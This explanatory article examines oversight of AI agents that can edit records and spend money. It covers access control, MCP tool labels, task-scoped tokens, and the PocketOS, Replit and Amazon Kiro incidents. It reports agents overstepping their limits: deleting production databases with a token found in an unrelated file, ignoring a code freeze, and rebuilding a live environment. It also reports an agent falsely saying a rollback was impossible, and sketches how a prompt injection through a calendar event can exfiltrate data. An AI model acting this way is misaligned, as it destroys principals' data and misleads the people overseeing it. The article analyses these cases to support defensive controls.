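# From read-only assistants to agents that edit records and spend money in company systems: what changes for oversight

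## What changes when an assistant can edit records and spend money

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses and carries out steps toward a goal, using other programs as tools. Companies connect agents to the systems that hold their mail, calendars, customer files, source code and accounts. Early versions of these products mostly searched those systems and drafted answers, and an employee decided what to do with the result. During 2025 and 2026, the large AI vendors added tools that let the model itself edit records, send messages and delete files, and some that let it start payments. Oversight of agents is how a company decides what an agent may do, prevents it from doing other things, finds out what it did and repairs any damage. Most of the methods come from accounting and computer security and are older than AI.

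### Oversight of a read-only assistant

Anthropic's connector for Microsoft 365 links its model, Claude, to a company's Outlook mail, Teams chats, calendars and files. In May 2026 *Connect to Microsoft 365*, a help page for users, still listed the connector as read-only. Claude could find a planning document or summarise the emails about a product launch, but it could not send an email, change a calendar invitation, or create, edit or delete anything else. It also worked within the permissions of the employee who asked, so it could not read a private Teams channel that the employee could not open.

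Such an access rule protects confidential material but doesn't prevent wrong answers. Suppose the assistant reports that the company owes a customer a refund of $4,000, when the contract gives $400. The employee who has to enter the refund may check the contract, find the figure odd, or ask a colleague. A tired employee will copy the figure. Still, the error can't reach the accounts without getting past someone who knows the business and is responsible for the entry. That person is the real safeguard, and the company never had to set it up, because a read-only assistant can't enter the refund itself.

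Once the agent enters the refund itself, that check is gone unless the company builds a new one. The access rule hasn't changed, but the permission that let the employee issue refunds now lets the agent issue them too, and much faster than a person could. The customer may be the first person to notice a mistake.

### Reading, writing and buying

A tool call is a single request by an agent to another program, such as "update this record". A read action is a tool call that fetches information and leaves the other system unchanged. A write action changes something outside the conversation, such as by editing or deleting a record, sending a message, or deploying a new version of a program. A purchase action is a write action that commits the principal (the person or organisation the agent acts for) to a payment or contract. Purchases have a separate term because they involve another party. A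 company can restore an edited record from its own backup, but it usually needs the seller's consent to cancel an order.

Credentials and authority are easy to confuse. A credential is a secret, such as a token or key, that a system accepts as proof that it should carry out a request. Authority is what the principal has decided the agent may do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for heads of corporate security, states that "a runtime credential is not task authority." For example, an employee's company card works in any shop, even if the travel policy covers only trains and hotels, because the card terminal checks the card and has no access to the policy. Similarly, almost every system an agent uses checks the agent's credential but has no access to what the principal has decided the agent may do.

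The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with the consultancy Capgemini, divides an agent's authority into permission to read, write, execute, communicate and transact. It says organisations have to explicitly grant the power to make binding commitments. Its foreword reports that organisations understand what an agent can do but struggle to define what it should have authority to do. This finding comes from working groups and interviews with practitioners, so it doesn't measure how common the problem is.

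### Controls that companies already apply to staff

Companies have four broad ways of controlling what an agent does. Access control limits which systems and operations a human or software identity can use. Approval makes an action wait for a decision by someone or something other than the agent. Audit keeps a record that links an action and its result to the agent and the principal behind it. Reversal restores the earlier state or, where that is impossible, offsets the action with a new one, such as a refund for a payment.

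Companies apply these controls to their own staff under two rules. Least privilege gives each identity only the access its task needs. Segregation of duties forbids any one identity from both preparing and approving a sensitive transaction, so the clerk who enters a supplier's bank details should not also release the payment. Agents make both rules harder to follow. An agent that runs on an employee's credentials can do everything the employee can, which is nearly always more than the task needs. If the same agent drafts and confirms a payment, one identity has done both jobs. Adding a second agent may not help much. The World Economic Forum points out that many agents in a company may run on the same underlying model and share its weaknesses, so a reviewing agent could repeat the error it was supposed to catch.

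The playbook also compares deploying an agent to hiring an employee, who starts with narrow duties and gets wider ones as trust grows. It acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. An agent has no clear legal status, no moral responsibility and no reputation to lose. Such things do much to keep employees within their authority, so an agent needs enforced limits in their place.

### The invoice agent and the subscription

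OpenAI gives an example of an action that is wrong even though the credential, the supplier and the amount are all in order. A company's invoice-processing agent finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent can't process invoices without the service, so it tries to renew the subscription. The supplier is on the permitted list and the price is below the payment limit, but a renewal is a new contract with legal consequences, and nobody gave the agent the task of making contracts.

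OpenAI compares how an employee, conventional software and an agent would handle the same work:

| | Employee | Fixed software | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| An approved invoice | Reviews and submits it | Matches it against set rules and processes it | Interprets the request and uses approved tools to process it |
| A subscription about to lapse | Recognises a new commitment and refers it upward | Stops, because its rules do not cover the case | May infer that renewal serves the task and attempt to pay |
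| What sets the limit | An approval policy for the role | Validation rules | Authority limited to the task, and approval from outside the agent |

Fixed software is safe here because it is rigid. The agent is useful because it can handle cases its developers did not foresee, such as the renewal. It can exceed its authority without malfunctioning or being attacked, because a sensible step toward its goal may lie outside that authority.

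The guide proposes tying the agent's authority to the task. When an employee starts a piece of work, the system issues a token that states the task's purpose and scope and binds them to that employee and agent. The agent exchanges the token for short-lived credentials, each valid for one resource and one kind of action. Anything beyond the scope needs a new grant or an approval, so routine invoices go through, but the renewal has to wait for a person.

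This is sound but incomplete, because someone still has to define the difference between paying a bill and making a commitment in a form that a payment system can check. The guide does not do this for its own example. An old accounting rule, to pay only against an approved purchase order, would largely provide that check. A renewal that nobody ordered has no purchase order, so the payment system would refuse it whatever the agent had inferred. Other tasks have no equivalent of the purchase order. For example, an agent whose task is to "keep the customer happy" could justify almost any refund.

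### Reach, blast radius and maximum completed effect

OpenAI defines three quantities for judging how much harm a deployment could do. The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible after all enforced controls are applied. The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome the agent can cause before it needs another independent decision.

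Suppose an invoice agent can read every supplier record and pay any supplier, and the payment system caps its payments at $20,000 a day. Its reachable surface is the whole supplier file and the whole payment function. Its blast radius includes a loss of $20,000 a day and the exposure of the supplier records. If a manager has to release each day's budget that morning, the maximum completed effect in money is $20,000. If the manager releases five days' budget every Monday, it is $100,000, even though the agent's access and daily cap are the same.

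An instruction in the agent's prompt, such as "never renew subscriptions", changes none of these figures, because only enforced limits count. The guide calls instructions alone a weak defence and advises companies to put each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, such as a payment threshold in the payment system or a rule against unsafe changes in the code repository. In its example, a coding agent assigned to fix a bug finds text in the repository telling it to install an unapproved software package and switch off a security test. The agent may well comply. But if it can propose changes but not merge them, and the repository blocks the package, the harm does not reach the running product.

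Reading records also carries risk. It leaves the other system unchanged, but a company can often restore a deleted record from a backup and cannot take back a disclosure. The guide describes an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies, which a person approves before they go out. This limits what the agent can send in replies, but the agent has still read sensitive records, and approval does not block other ways the information might leave.

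A post by Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind an open standard (MCP) for connecting models to tools, describes how information gets out by such a path. It discusses what the programmer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a means of communicating with the outside. Attackers can plant instructions in a web page or an email, a technique known as prompt injection, and language models cannot reliably tell these from their user's instructions. An agent with all three capabilities may therefore read private data and send it to the attacker. Researchers demonstrated the attack with a malicious event description in Google Calendar, a calendar tool and a tool that runs code. The calendar tool would have been fairly harmless on its own, but became dangerous when it was available in the same session as the code tool.

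### Tool labels in the Model Context Protocol

In MCP, a server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the application that passes the model's tool calls to it. Since March 2025 the standard has let servers attach labels to their tools, so that a client can tell a search from a deletion. Model Context Protocol lists four that bear on risk:

| Label | What it describes | Assumed value if missing | What a client might do |
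|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged | false | Skip the confirmation if true |
| `destructiveHint` | Whether a change may destroy something, rather than only add | true | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Whether a repeat of the same call is safe | false | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | Whether the tool deals with outside entities | true | Treat the output with suspicion |

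The defaults are cautious, so a tool without labels is treated as one that can make destructive changes and reach the outside world. If a user asks an agent to clean up old files and the agent calls a deletion tool, the client can show the user the list of files and wait for approval. Confirmation prompts like this are the most common use of the labels.

These labels are only hints. Whoever runs a server can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files, and nothing in the Model Context Protocol prevents this. The protocol's reference page for developers, *Class ToolAnnotations*, states that clients should never base decisions about tool use on labels from untrusted servers. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked what a client could do with a flag it could not trust. The project chose to let each client decide how much weight to give the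 labels. According to the project's post, many servers ship without labels, clients differ in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults, and most clients treat the installation of a server as a sign of trust.

Even an honest label describes only its own tool, not the others in the session. A client might reasonably run an email search without asking because the tool is read-only, but if the session also contains a tool for posting to the web, that search could be the first half of a data theft. The project advises using labels for prompts and convenience, and relying on network controls, isolated environments and the system that grants access for guarantees.

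### How far products had moved by late 2026

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* record the move from reading to writing. On October 17, 2025, OpenAI began a beta in which companies could build connectors that both read and write, for example to update a customer database. Three weeks later, administrators could allow a custom connector's read actions and block its write actions. A batch of partner connectors that November, including one for the payment company Stripe, still only fetched content. In December, a connector for Atlassian's software could create issues in Jira, a program for tracking work, with the user approving each action in the chat.

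Assistants also gained write access to ordinary office software in 2026. On March 13 the Google and Microsoft apps gained write actions such as drafting emails, creating spreadsheets and setting up meetings, all off until an administrator enabled them. In April ChatGPT became able to send mail from a shared mailbox and delete events on a shared calendar. Later that month OpenAI introduced workspace agents, which colleagues share and can schedule to run with nobody present.

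Anthropic's connector changed even faster. By July 2026, the help page that had described it as read-only said Claude could modify Microsoft 365 data if an administrator had enabled write tools. By November, those tools covered email, calendars, files and Teams messages. *Set up the Microsoft 365 connector*, Anthropic's page for administrators, lists three main settings for each write tool: Always allow, Needs approval and Blocked. Some Teams tools offer fewer choices in older installations.

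For most organisations that installed the connector before November 9, 2026, Claude also asks the user before every use of 11 tools, including those that send email and change calendar events. Anthropic plans to lift that restriction on or after December 9. Users will then be able to let Claude send email without asking if the administrator has chosen "Always allow" for that tool. At the same time, any write tool still blocked by default, rather than by an administrator's choice, will switch to "Needs approval". More tools will therefore become available even if the administrator does nothing, though a person will have to approve each use of them.

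The same page shows that, even within one product, some actions are easier to trace or undo than others. Files that Claude deletes go to the recycle bin. Emails it sends have a header that identifies them as an agent's work, but its file edits, calendar changes and Teams messages have no such label. When it changes a meeting, Microsoft 365 automatically sends the attendees notifications that nobody can recall.

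The terms are stricter for financial transactions such as asset trades, which some ChatGPT plugins let users in the United States carry out. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, each transaction needs a separate, explicit confirmation in a step that the financial provider controls. A saved permission for the app does not count as standing permission to trade.

ChatGPT administrators have four separate things to set or check, according to OpenAI's help pages. Role controls determine which employees can use an app. Authorisation by the outside provider, such as Google or Microsoft, determines which account the app uses and with what rights. Action controls determine which operations are available, and app permissions determine when ChatGPT asks before using them. As of early December 2026, the permissions in OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*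 ranged from Always ask, through Allow read actions and Allow low-risk actions, to Allow all actions. OpenAI offers Allow all actions only for some individual apps and warns that it carries elevated risk. Administrators can also decide in advance what happens when an update adds new actions to an app. This matters because a connector that only reads today may gain a write action in its next version.

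These settings differ in strength. Changing app permissions affects only when ChatGPT asks for approval; the agent's access stays the same. Revoking a right at the provider removes the access itself. If an administrator withdraws the right to send Teams messages in Entra, Microsoft's identity management system, Claude cannot send them. Anthropic states that such changes take effect immediately for everyone in the organisation. An administrator can accidentally undo this by later repeating the general consent step, perhaps to fix an unrelated error, because that step grants the write permissions again.

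The parameter constraint is the setting that comes closest to expressing authority. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) describes it as an enforceable rule on a tool's inputs. For example, a company can restrict an email tool to recipients at its own domain. But a constraint on supplier and amount would have allowed the subscription renewal, because both were acceptable.

OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) explains that workspace agents need human approval for write actions by default, but the employee who builds an agent can change this. In the chat program Slack, an agent generally uses a shared connection or one its builder set up, because Slack cannot pause the run for each user to sign in. A colleague who makes a request in the channel may therefore trigger an action that their own account would not permit.

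### Questions to ask of an agent's action

Vendor documentation of this kind establishes which switches exist. How companies set them, and whether they hold when an agent does something unexpected, only particular cases can show, and four questions help in reading one:

- Whose authority did the agent use? A valid credential leaves this open, as the invoice agent shows, and so does the name of the employee whose account it ran on.
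- What could have stopped the action before it took effect? An enforced limit at the affected system counts for more than an instruction to the agent. Once the action is under way, ending the task and revoking the credential are separate steps, since a token that another service already holds may go on working.
- What did the systems record, and can an investigator get from the changed record or the payment back to the person who set the task?
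- What could the company undo by itself, what could it only offset with a refund or a correction, and what was beyond repair?

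## PocketOS: a database deleted with a token the agent found

PocketOS is a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and customer records for car rental businesses. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers relied on, with a single call to the cloud provider Railway. The agent was Cursor, an AI code editor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and it used a credential that PocketOS had created for a different job.

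### The deletion and the recovery

The founder, Jer Crane, gave the first account the next day in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, the unit of storage that holds a database's files. To do this, it needed a token for Railway's application programming interface (API), which programs use to send Railway instructions. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task and sent a single `volumeDelete` request with a volume's ID. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups attached to the volume. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old.

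On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental businesses had no record of them. Crane restored the old copy and spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from Stripe payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Businesses that had signed up recently were missing from the restored database, but Stripe was still billing them. Restoring one system can leave it inconsistent with others, which makes rollback across several systems harder than restoring a backup.

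Railway recovered the missing data on Sunday, according to Leib's (2026) ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC that his team restored it within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. But Crane wrote that he had alerted Cooper publicly on X within ten minutes of the deletion, and that more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible.

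Reports disagree about the dates. Crane said the deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, the day after April 23, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also gives April 24. ABC's report describes Sunday as the day after the incident, which would put the deletion on Saturday, when Crane posted. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, is dated April 27 and mentions a 30-hour outage, but 30 hours was how long Crane had been waiting when he wrote. By then his customers were working again from the old copy, and the last three months of data were still missing. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) dates Crane's announcement of the recovery to Monday, April 27, perhaps because of a difference in time zones.

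### Where Crane and Railway disagree

Railway published its own account the following Tuesday. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirmed that the agent had found the token on the user's machine and that the API had carried out the deletion immediately. The two accounts differ mainly on tokens and backups.

Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource, so every token was effectively a master key. Abdelwahab answered that narrower tokens existed and that this one was account-scoped, the broadest kind. Railway's *Public API*, a documentation page, partly supports him, since it describes a project token that covers a single environment. But it describes no way to restrict any token to one kind of operation, such as managing web addresses. Abdelwahab also conceded that Railway's token-creation process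 didn't make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required.

Crane could cite Railway's *Backups*, whose list of known limitations includes the line "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, Railway's website for customers, and that the company also kept disaster backups at another site. The recovery shows that a copy survived, but Crane could not reach it himself, and other customers could not count on it. Eleven days earlier, in the Railway help forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) had reported deleting the wrong volume through the same API call. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The thread mentions no disaster backup or recovery.

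The account of the agent's earlier steps comes from Crane. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery. Crane asked the agent for an explanation and published its reply, which said that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Live Science points out that a language model produces such a reply from patterns in its training data and from the conversation, and that the reply may lean towards what the user wants to hear. It is therefore weak evidence of why the agent acted. The technical part is at least plausible, because Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* describes a "volume instance" as a volume in one particular environment, and the agent's request contained a volume ID but no environment.

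### What the same agent could have done with each token

The agent's token was a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it. When a program sends a request with the token, the receiving system checks that the token is valid and covers the operation, but not who is sending it or why. Abdelwahab wrote that the API handled the agent's request as it would have handled one from a deployment script. Crane had meant the token only for adding and removing custom domains, the web addresses of PocketOS's services, but nothing in the token recorded that limit.

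Suppose that staging and production are two environments of one Railway project, and that this project sits in the company's workspace, the area its team shares. The founder also has a private side project in another workspace. The agent finds a token and sends the same request to delete the production volume:

| Token the agent finds | What the token reaches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Everything the founder can access, in every workspace | The deletion succeeds, and the side project is exposed too |
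| Workspace | Everything in the company's workspace | The deletion succeeds, but the side project is out of reach |
| Project, for staging | The staging environment | Railway refuses the request, and any damage stays in staging |
| Project, for production | The production environment | The environment is in scope, but Railway may not accept this operation from a project token |

Crane could have chosen a workspace token instead of an account token, but that would not have prevented the deletion. A project token limited to staging would have, but it probably could not have managed custom domains, which was the job Crane created the original token for. A user said in *Railway CLI returns "Unauthorized" on add --repo and domain* that project tokens cannot attach custom domains. Railway's support bot said in *Railway CLI rejects newly created tokens for non-interactive CI auth* that project tokens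 support only deployment commands in the company's command-line program. If these answers are right, any token that could manage PocketOS's domains could also delete its databases, so Railway did not offer Crane a token that met the rule of least privilege.

People also turn to broad tokens when they cannot get narrow ones to work. About two years before the incident, a user named pascal asked on the forum for a token limited to one project (*API key with restricted scope?*). Pascal could not get the project token to work and was advised to use an account token instead. Pascal kept trying and discovered that project tokens needed a differently named header, which Railway's documentation did not mention at the time.

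### Why the written rules did not stop the agent

PocketOS had given the agent safety rules, and Cursor's own instructions to the model contained similar ones. The rule the agent quoted afterwards forbade destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user explicitly asked for them. The rule's wording did not cover a request to a cloud provider, although most developers would have understood that the same caution applied.

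Better wording in the instructions would have given only limited protection. The model works out its next step from text that includes those instructions, so they can make a deletion less likely, but they have no effect on what Railway's API will accept. Crane drew the same conclusion: "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." He also cited an earlier case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands.

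The best-known earlier case involved Replit, a company whose agent builds and runs software for its users. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was using it to build an application. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software, and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted his production database anyway, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. It then reported that a rollback was impossible, which was false. Software teams often enforce a freeze by locking the code repository, but Lemkin's freeze existed only as text in a chat. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones. With that separation, an agent working on the development copy has no access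 to live data, however it interprets its instructions.

Railway's customers still have to rely on instructions to the agent for some purposes. A few months after the PocketOS incident, dimau asked in the forum thread *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* for a read-only token, so that an agent could not delete production data. According to the accepted answer, Railway had no such token, and users should tell the agent in writing to ask before doing anything destructive.

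### What Railway changed

Until August 2025, deleting a Railway volume was final. Railway then announced in *Image Upgrades, Passkeys, Restore Deleted Volumes* (2025) that customers would have 48 hours to restore a deleted volume with one click. This grace period applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. The API still deleted volumes immediately, and Railway's developer documentation warned that the call was permanent. The agent used the API, so the grace period did not apply to its deletion.

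After the incident, Railway applied the 48-hour window to deletions through the API as well, as its *Changelog #0288* records, and also delayed the deletion of backups. These changes make a loss recoverable but don't prevent it. The agent's request would presumably still have taken PocketOS's database out of service, but Crane could have restored it himself within minutes. Recovery also depends on somebody noticing the deletion before the window closes. Crane noticed almost immediately, but a company might not miss a rarely used archive for weeks.

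The delay covers only the deletion of a volume, but an agent can destroy the data inside a volume without deleting the volume itself. Some weeks later, docrocket-mad reported in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* that a database command had wiped a production database. The customer had read about PocketOS and asked for the same disaster recovery. The customer was told on the forum that Railway's safeguards did not apply because the volume was intact, and that only backups the customer had set up could help.

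The other measures in Abdelwahab's post could prevent a loss, but most of them existed before April 24 and the agent bypassed them. One is Railway's remote server for agents, which uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The user approves access in a browser through OAuth, a standard for granting an application limited rights, and chooses which workspaces or projects to share. Railway's OAuth access tokens expire after an hour. If PocketOS had been able to manage its domains with such a token, a copy left in a file would almost certainly have been useless by the time the agent found it. However, Railway now connects editors to this server by default through its command-line program, which reuses the employee's own login. The agent then shares the employee's identity, which creates other risks even if no token is left in a file.

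Staged changes are the other preventive measure. Railway collects an agent's proposed changes and holds them until somebody deploys them. Such a review would have prevented the loss if the reviewer had noticed a production volume in the list of changes. But the remote server gives agents a tool called `accept-deploy`, which commits staged changes. Railway labels the tool as destructive and relies on the client to ask the user first. Clients can ignore such labels, which lets the same agent prepare a change and approve it.

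One tool on the server's fixed list passes plain-language requests to Railway's own agent, which has a much broader set of tools. Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed list makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong. Railway does stage its own agent's destructive operations for review, so the protection again depends on who accepts them.

### Permissions for a single task

Task-scoped access, which OpenAI proposes for its invoice agent, limits an agent's permissions to one task, and the affected system enforces the limit. For PocketOS's domains, a token could allow only adding and removing web addresses for one service, and expire at the end of the day. If an agent found that token and sent the same `volumeDelete` request, Railway would refuse the request.

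The hard part is carrying the limits all the way to the system that acts. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, give the example of a user who lets an agent send one particular summary to Alice. The user's policy correctly records the content and the recipient, but the system then issues a credential that merely permits sending mail. The mail service checks this credential correctly and would still let the agent send anything to anyone. Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as a formula:

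α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

Here P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it. E is the set of all effects these allow, α translates those effects into the terms of the policy, and ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy permits. The condition is that the controls must not allow anything the policy forbids. For Crane's token, P was "add and remove domains", but E included deleting every volume in the account, so the condition failed on the day he created the token, whether or not an agent ever used it.

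Some systems that hold data now enforce a limit of this kind themselves. Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents (General availability)* (2026) describes a limit that administrators of Snowflake's data platform can set on agents' rights. An agent acting for a user gets only the user's rights that the limit also allows. The limit applies only while an agent is active, so Snowflake has to know that an agent is involved. Railway could not have known from the PocketOS request that an agent had sent it, because the request looked like one from any script.

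A task-scoped credential can also remain valid after the task's limit has run out. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item that delegates the purchase to two other agents and allows each to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the company ends up with two items. To prevent this, the system needs a shared record in which an agent reserves the item before buying it.

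Somebody must also decide what access the task requires, and often nobody knows at the start. An agent sent to fix a credential mismatch may need to replace a password, edit a setting or do nothing at all, and it needs some access to the system to find out which. If the company grants too little, the agent stops at every step to ask for more, but access that covers every possibility is much like what an account token gives.

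Zhou and Zhang suggest staged authorisation. The company first permits limited exploration, and the agent then looks for a plan that is good enough for the goal and needs only the permissions it already has. Anything beyond them needs separate approval. This applies least privilege to the choice of plan as well as to the permissions. The PocketOS agent's plan required permission to delete a volume, so a system that granted each plan whatever it needed would have allowed the deletion. Asking a developer for the correct staging credential instead would have required no new permission.

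An agent exploring Railway would need only read access. Railway's ordinary tokens do not offer a read-only option, but its *Scopes & User Consent* lists a viewer level for applications that connect through OAuth, restricted to projects the user selects. Even read access is risky, because exploring agents look through files, which is how the PocketOS agent found its token. Some coding tools use classifiers to block searches for credentials, but a classifier can miss one. The survey describes a stronger protection, in which a separate program holds the secrets, checks each request against the user's approval, and carries out the operation itself. The agent never holds a token, but the separate program has to distinguish changing a web address from deleting a database.

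## Amazon Kiro: an agent with its operator's permissions

Kiro is a coding agent made by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let it change a live system, and AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, went down in one of the company's two regions in mainland China. According to employees, AWS gave such tools the same permissions as the engineers who ran them, so Kiro, unlike the PocketOS agent, did not have to look for a credential.

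### The disruption and Amazon's explanation

The Financial Times made the story public in February 2026 in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the interruption lasted 13 hours. They said Kiro had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the set-up in which the service ran. Rebuilding from scratch is a common way to repair a test system, but rebuilding a live service leaves customers without it until the work is finished.

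Such a change would normally have needed a second person's approval, but the engineers involved were exempt. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and called the resulting outages small but "entirely foreseeable". The outages included an earlier disruption, which three employees linked to another Amazon tool, Q Developer.

Amazon responded in a public statement that the cause was a misconfigured role. A role is a named set of permissions that a person or program takes on to do a job. The company told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and called the incident "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". It also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action. In Amazon's view, the involvement of AI was a coincidence, because any other developer tool, or an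 engineer working by hand, could have caused the same interruption with that role.

Amazon also described the event as extremely limited, saying that it affected one service in one of 39 regions worldwide, did not touch computing, storage or databases, and led to no customer inquiries. Amazon called the interruption brief but did not give its length, so the statement neither confirms nor directly disputes the 13 hours. Afterwards, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

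Amazon's position on the earlier disruption is less clear. It first told the newspaper that both incidents were user error and that the earlier one had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". Its public statement then said it was entirely false that a second event had affected AWS. Both statements can be true if the system that failed was internal, but in that case Amazon is disputing what counts as an AWS outage, and an AI tool may still have disrupted an internal system.

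### What evidence would separate the two readings

The two accounts are largely compatible. A role that was too broad explains why the deletion was possible, and Kiro's choice of repair explains why it happened. Amazon is right that an engineer could have deleted the environment with the same role. Whether an engineer would have done so is another matter, and the answer depends on facts that neither side has published:

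| Evidence | Would support Amazon's reading | Would support the employees' reading |
|---|---|---|
| The role's settings and history | The role let anyone who held it skip the second approval | Engineers needed approval for their own changes, but not for Kiro's |
| Kiro's approval settings and prompts | The engineer saw that Kiro would delete a live environment and agreed | Kiro was running without prompts, or the prompt did not show what it would delete |
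| The engineer's instruction | It asked for a rebuild | It asked for a repair, and Kiro chose to rebuild |
| Failure rates for similar changes | About the same with and without agents | Higher with agents |

AWS posted a postmortem internally, which probably covers everything in the table except the failure rates. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. The Financial Times reported that the company wanted 80 per cent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. If use were that widespread, AI tools would have been in use before many outages even if they caused none, so two incidents are weak evidence about the failure rate. A useful comparison would measure how often changes of similar difficulty fail with and without an agent.

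The access failure is well established, since Amazon admits it. Amazon's claim that autonomy played no part is weaker. Kiro asks first by default, but an engineer can switch that off, and the employee's remark about letting the agent work without intervention suggests that this may have happened. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* argues that the late introduction of peer review is hard to reconcile with blaming the user. But peer review is a sensible response to either cause, so its adoption is only weak evidence for one over the other.

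### The reported sign-off rule of March 2026

A similar argument followed three weeks later over outages of Amazon's shopping website, which AWS does not run. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted a briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a trend of incidents. In the same note, senior vice-president Dave Treadwell wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need approval from more senior engineers for AI-assisted changes. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, wrote that, according to the Financial Times, somebody had deleted the reference to AI from a document before the meeting. She also cited a CNBC report that Treadwell planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the website.

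Amazon published a correction that denied much of this. The company said that only one of the incidents reviewed had involved AI tools, that none had involved AI-written code, and that reports of new approval requirements were false. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, reports the same denial from a spokesperson. A note written before a meeting may describe a proposal that managers later drop, so both the note and the denial could be accurate. The sign-off rule is therefore best treated as something a senior manager put in writing, not as established Amazon policy.

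In the one incident that did involve AI, an engineer followed inaccurate guidance that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said its systems then let the error have a broader impact than they should have. As with a read-only assistant, the engineer was supposed to catch the error before acting on it, but didn't.

### Impersonation and delegation

An agent can act for an employee by impersonation or by delegation. Under impersonation, the agent presents itself as the employee, and the system it connects to cannot tell them apart. Under delegation, the agent has its own identity, and each request names both the agent and the employee. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines both arrangements. It is a standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical rules.

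Impersonation need not give an agent full access, because the token can still be limited in scope or time. Kiro's operators may therefore have had two separate problems, a role that was too broad and an agent with no narrower role of its own. The employees described AI tools as an extension of the operator, which resembles impersonation, but they did not explain the technical set-up, and AWS may have recorded Kiro's involvement somewhere.

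Token exchange works as follows. Suppose an engineer called Maria asks a repair agent to fix her company's reporting service.

1. Maria signs in, which produces a subject token that represents her.
2. The agent obtains an actor token that represents itself.
3. The agent's software sends both tokens to an authorisation server, together with the system it wants to use and the scope of access it wants.
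4. The server checks the tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Maria. Her token can include a `may_act` field that names the agents allowed to do so.
5. The server issues a new token for the target system.

The contents of the new token might look like this:

```
{
  "sub":   "maria@example.com",
  "act":   { "sub": "repair-agent" },
  "aud":   "https://reports.example.com",
  "scope": "environment:read environment:update",
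  "exp":   1796480400
}
```

The `sub` field names the person, and `act` names the agent acting for her. The other fields give the system that should accept the token, the permitted operations and the expiry time. If the agent's software sends only Maria's token in step 3, the resulting token names only Maria, and the agent impersonates her. The standard makes the actor token optional and lets the server decide whether to issue a token that names both. A company can therefore adopt token exchange and still have agents that look like employees.

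### The overlap of three permissions

Naming the agent is useful for prevention only if the system also gives it less access than the employee. A sound rule is that an action goes ahead only if the user, the agent and the task all permit it:

effective permission = U ∩ A ∩ T

U is the set of actions the user may take, A is the set the agent may take for anyone, and T is the set the current task needs. The IETF standard does not require this rule because it leaves such decisions to each company's policy. Snowflake limits agents' sessions to actions in both U and A. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) supports the general principle in its post *Back to the Future*, arguing that authorisation should narrow as one party delegates it to the next.

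In the example, Maria may do anything in both the test and the live environment. The company never lets the agent delete a live environment, and her task, number T-418, concerns only the live one:

| | Test environment | Live environment |
|---|---|---|
| Maria (U) | Read, update, delete | Read, update, delete |
| Repair agent (A) | Read, update, delete | Read, update |
| Task T-418 (T) | Nothing | Any operation |
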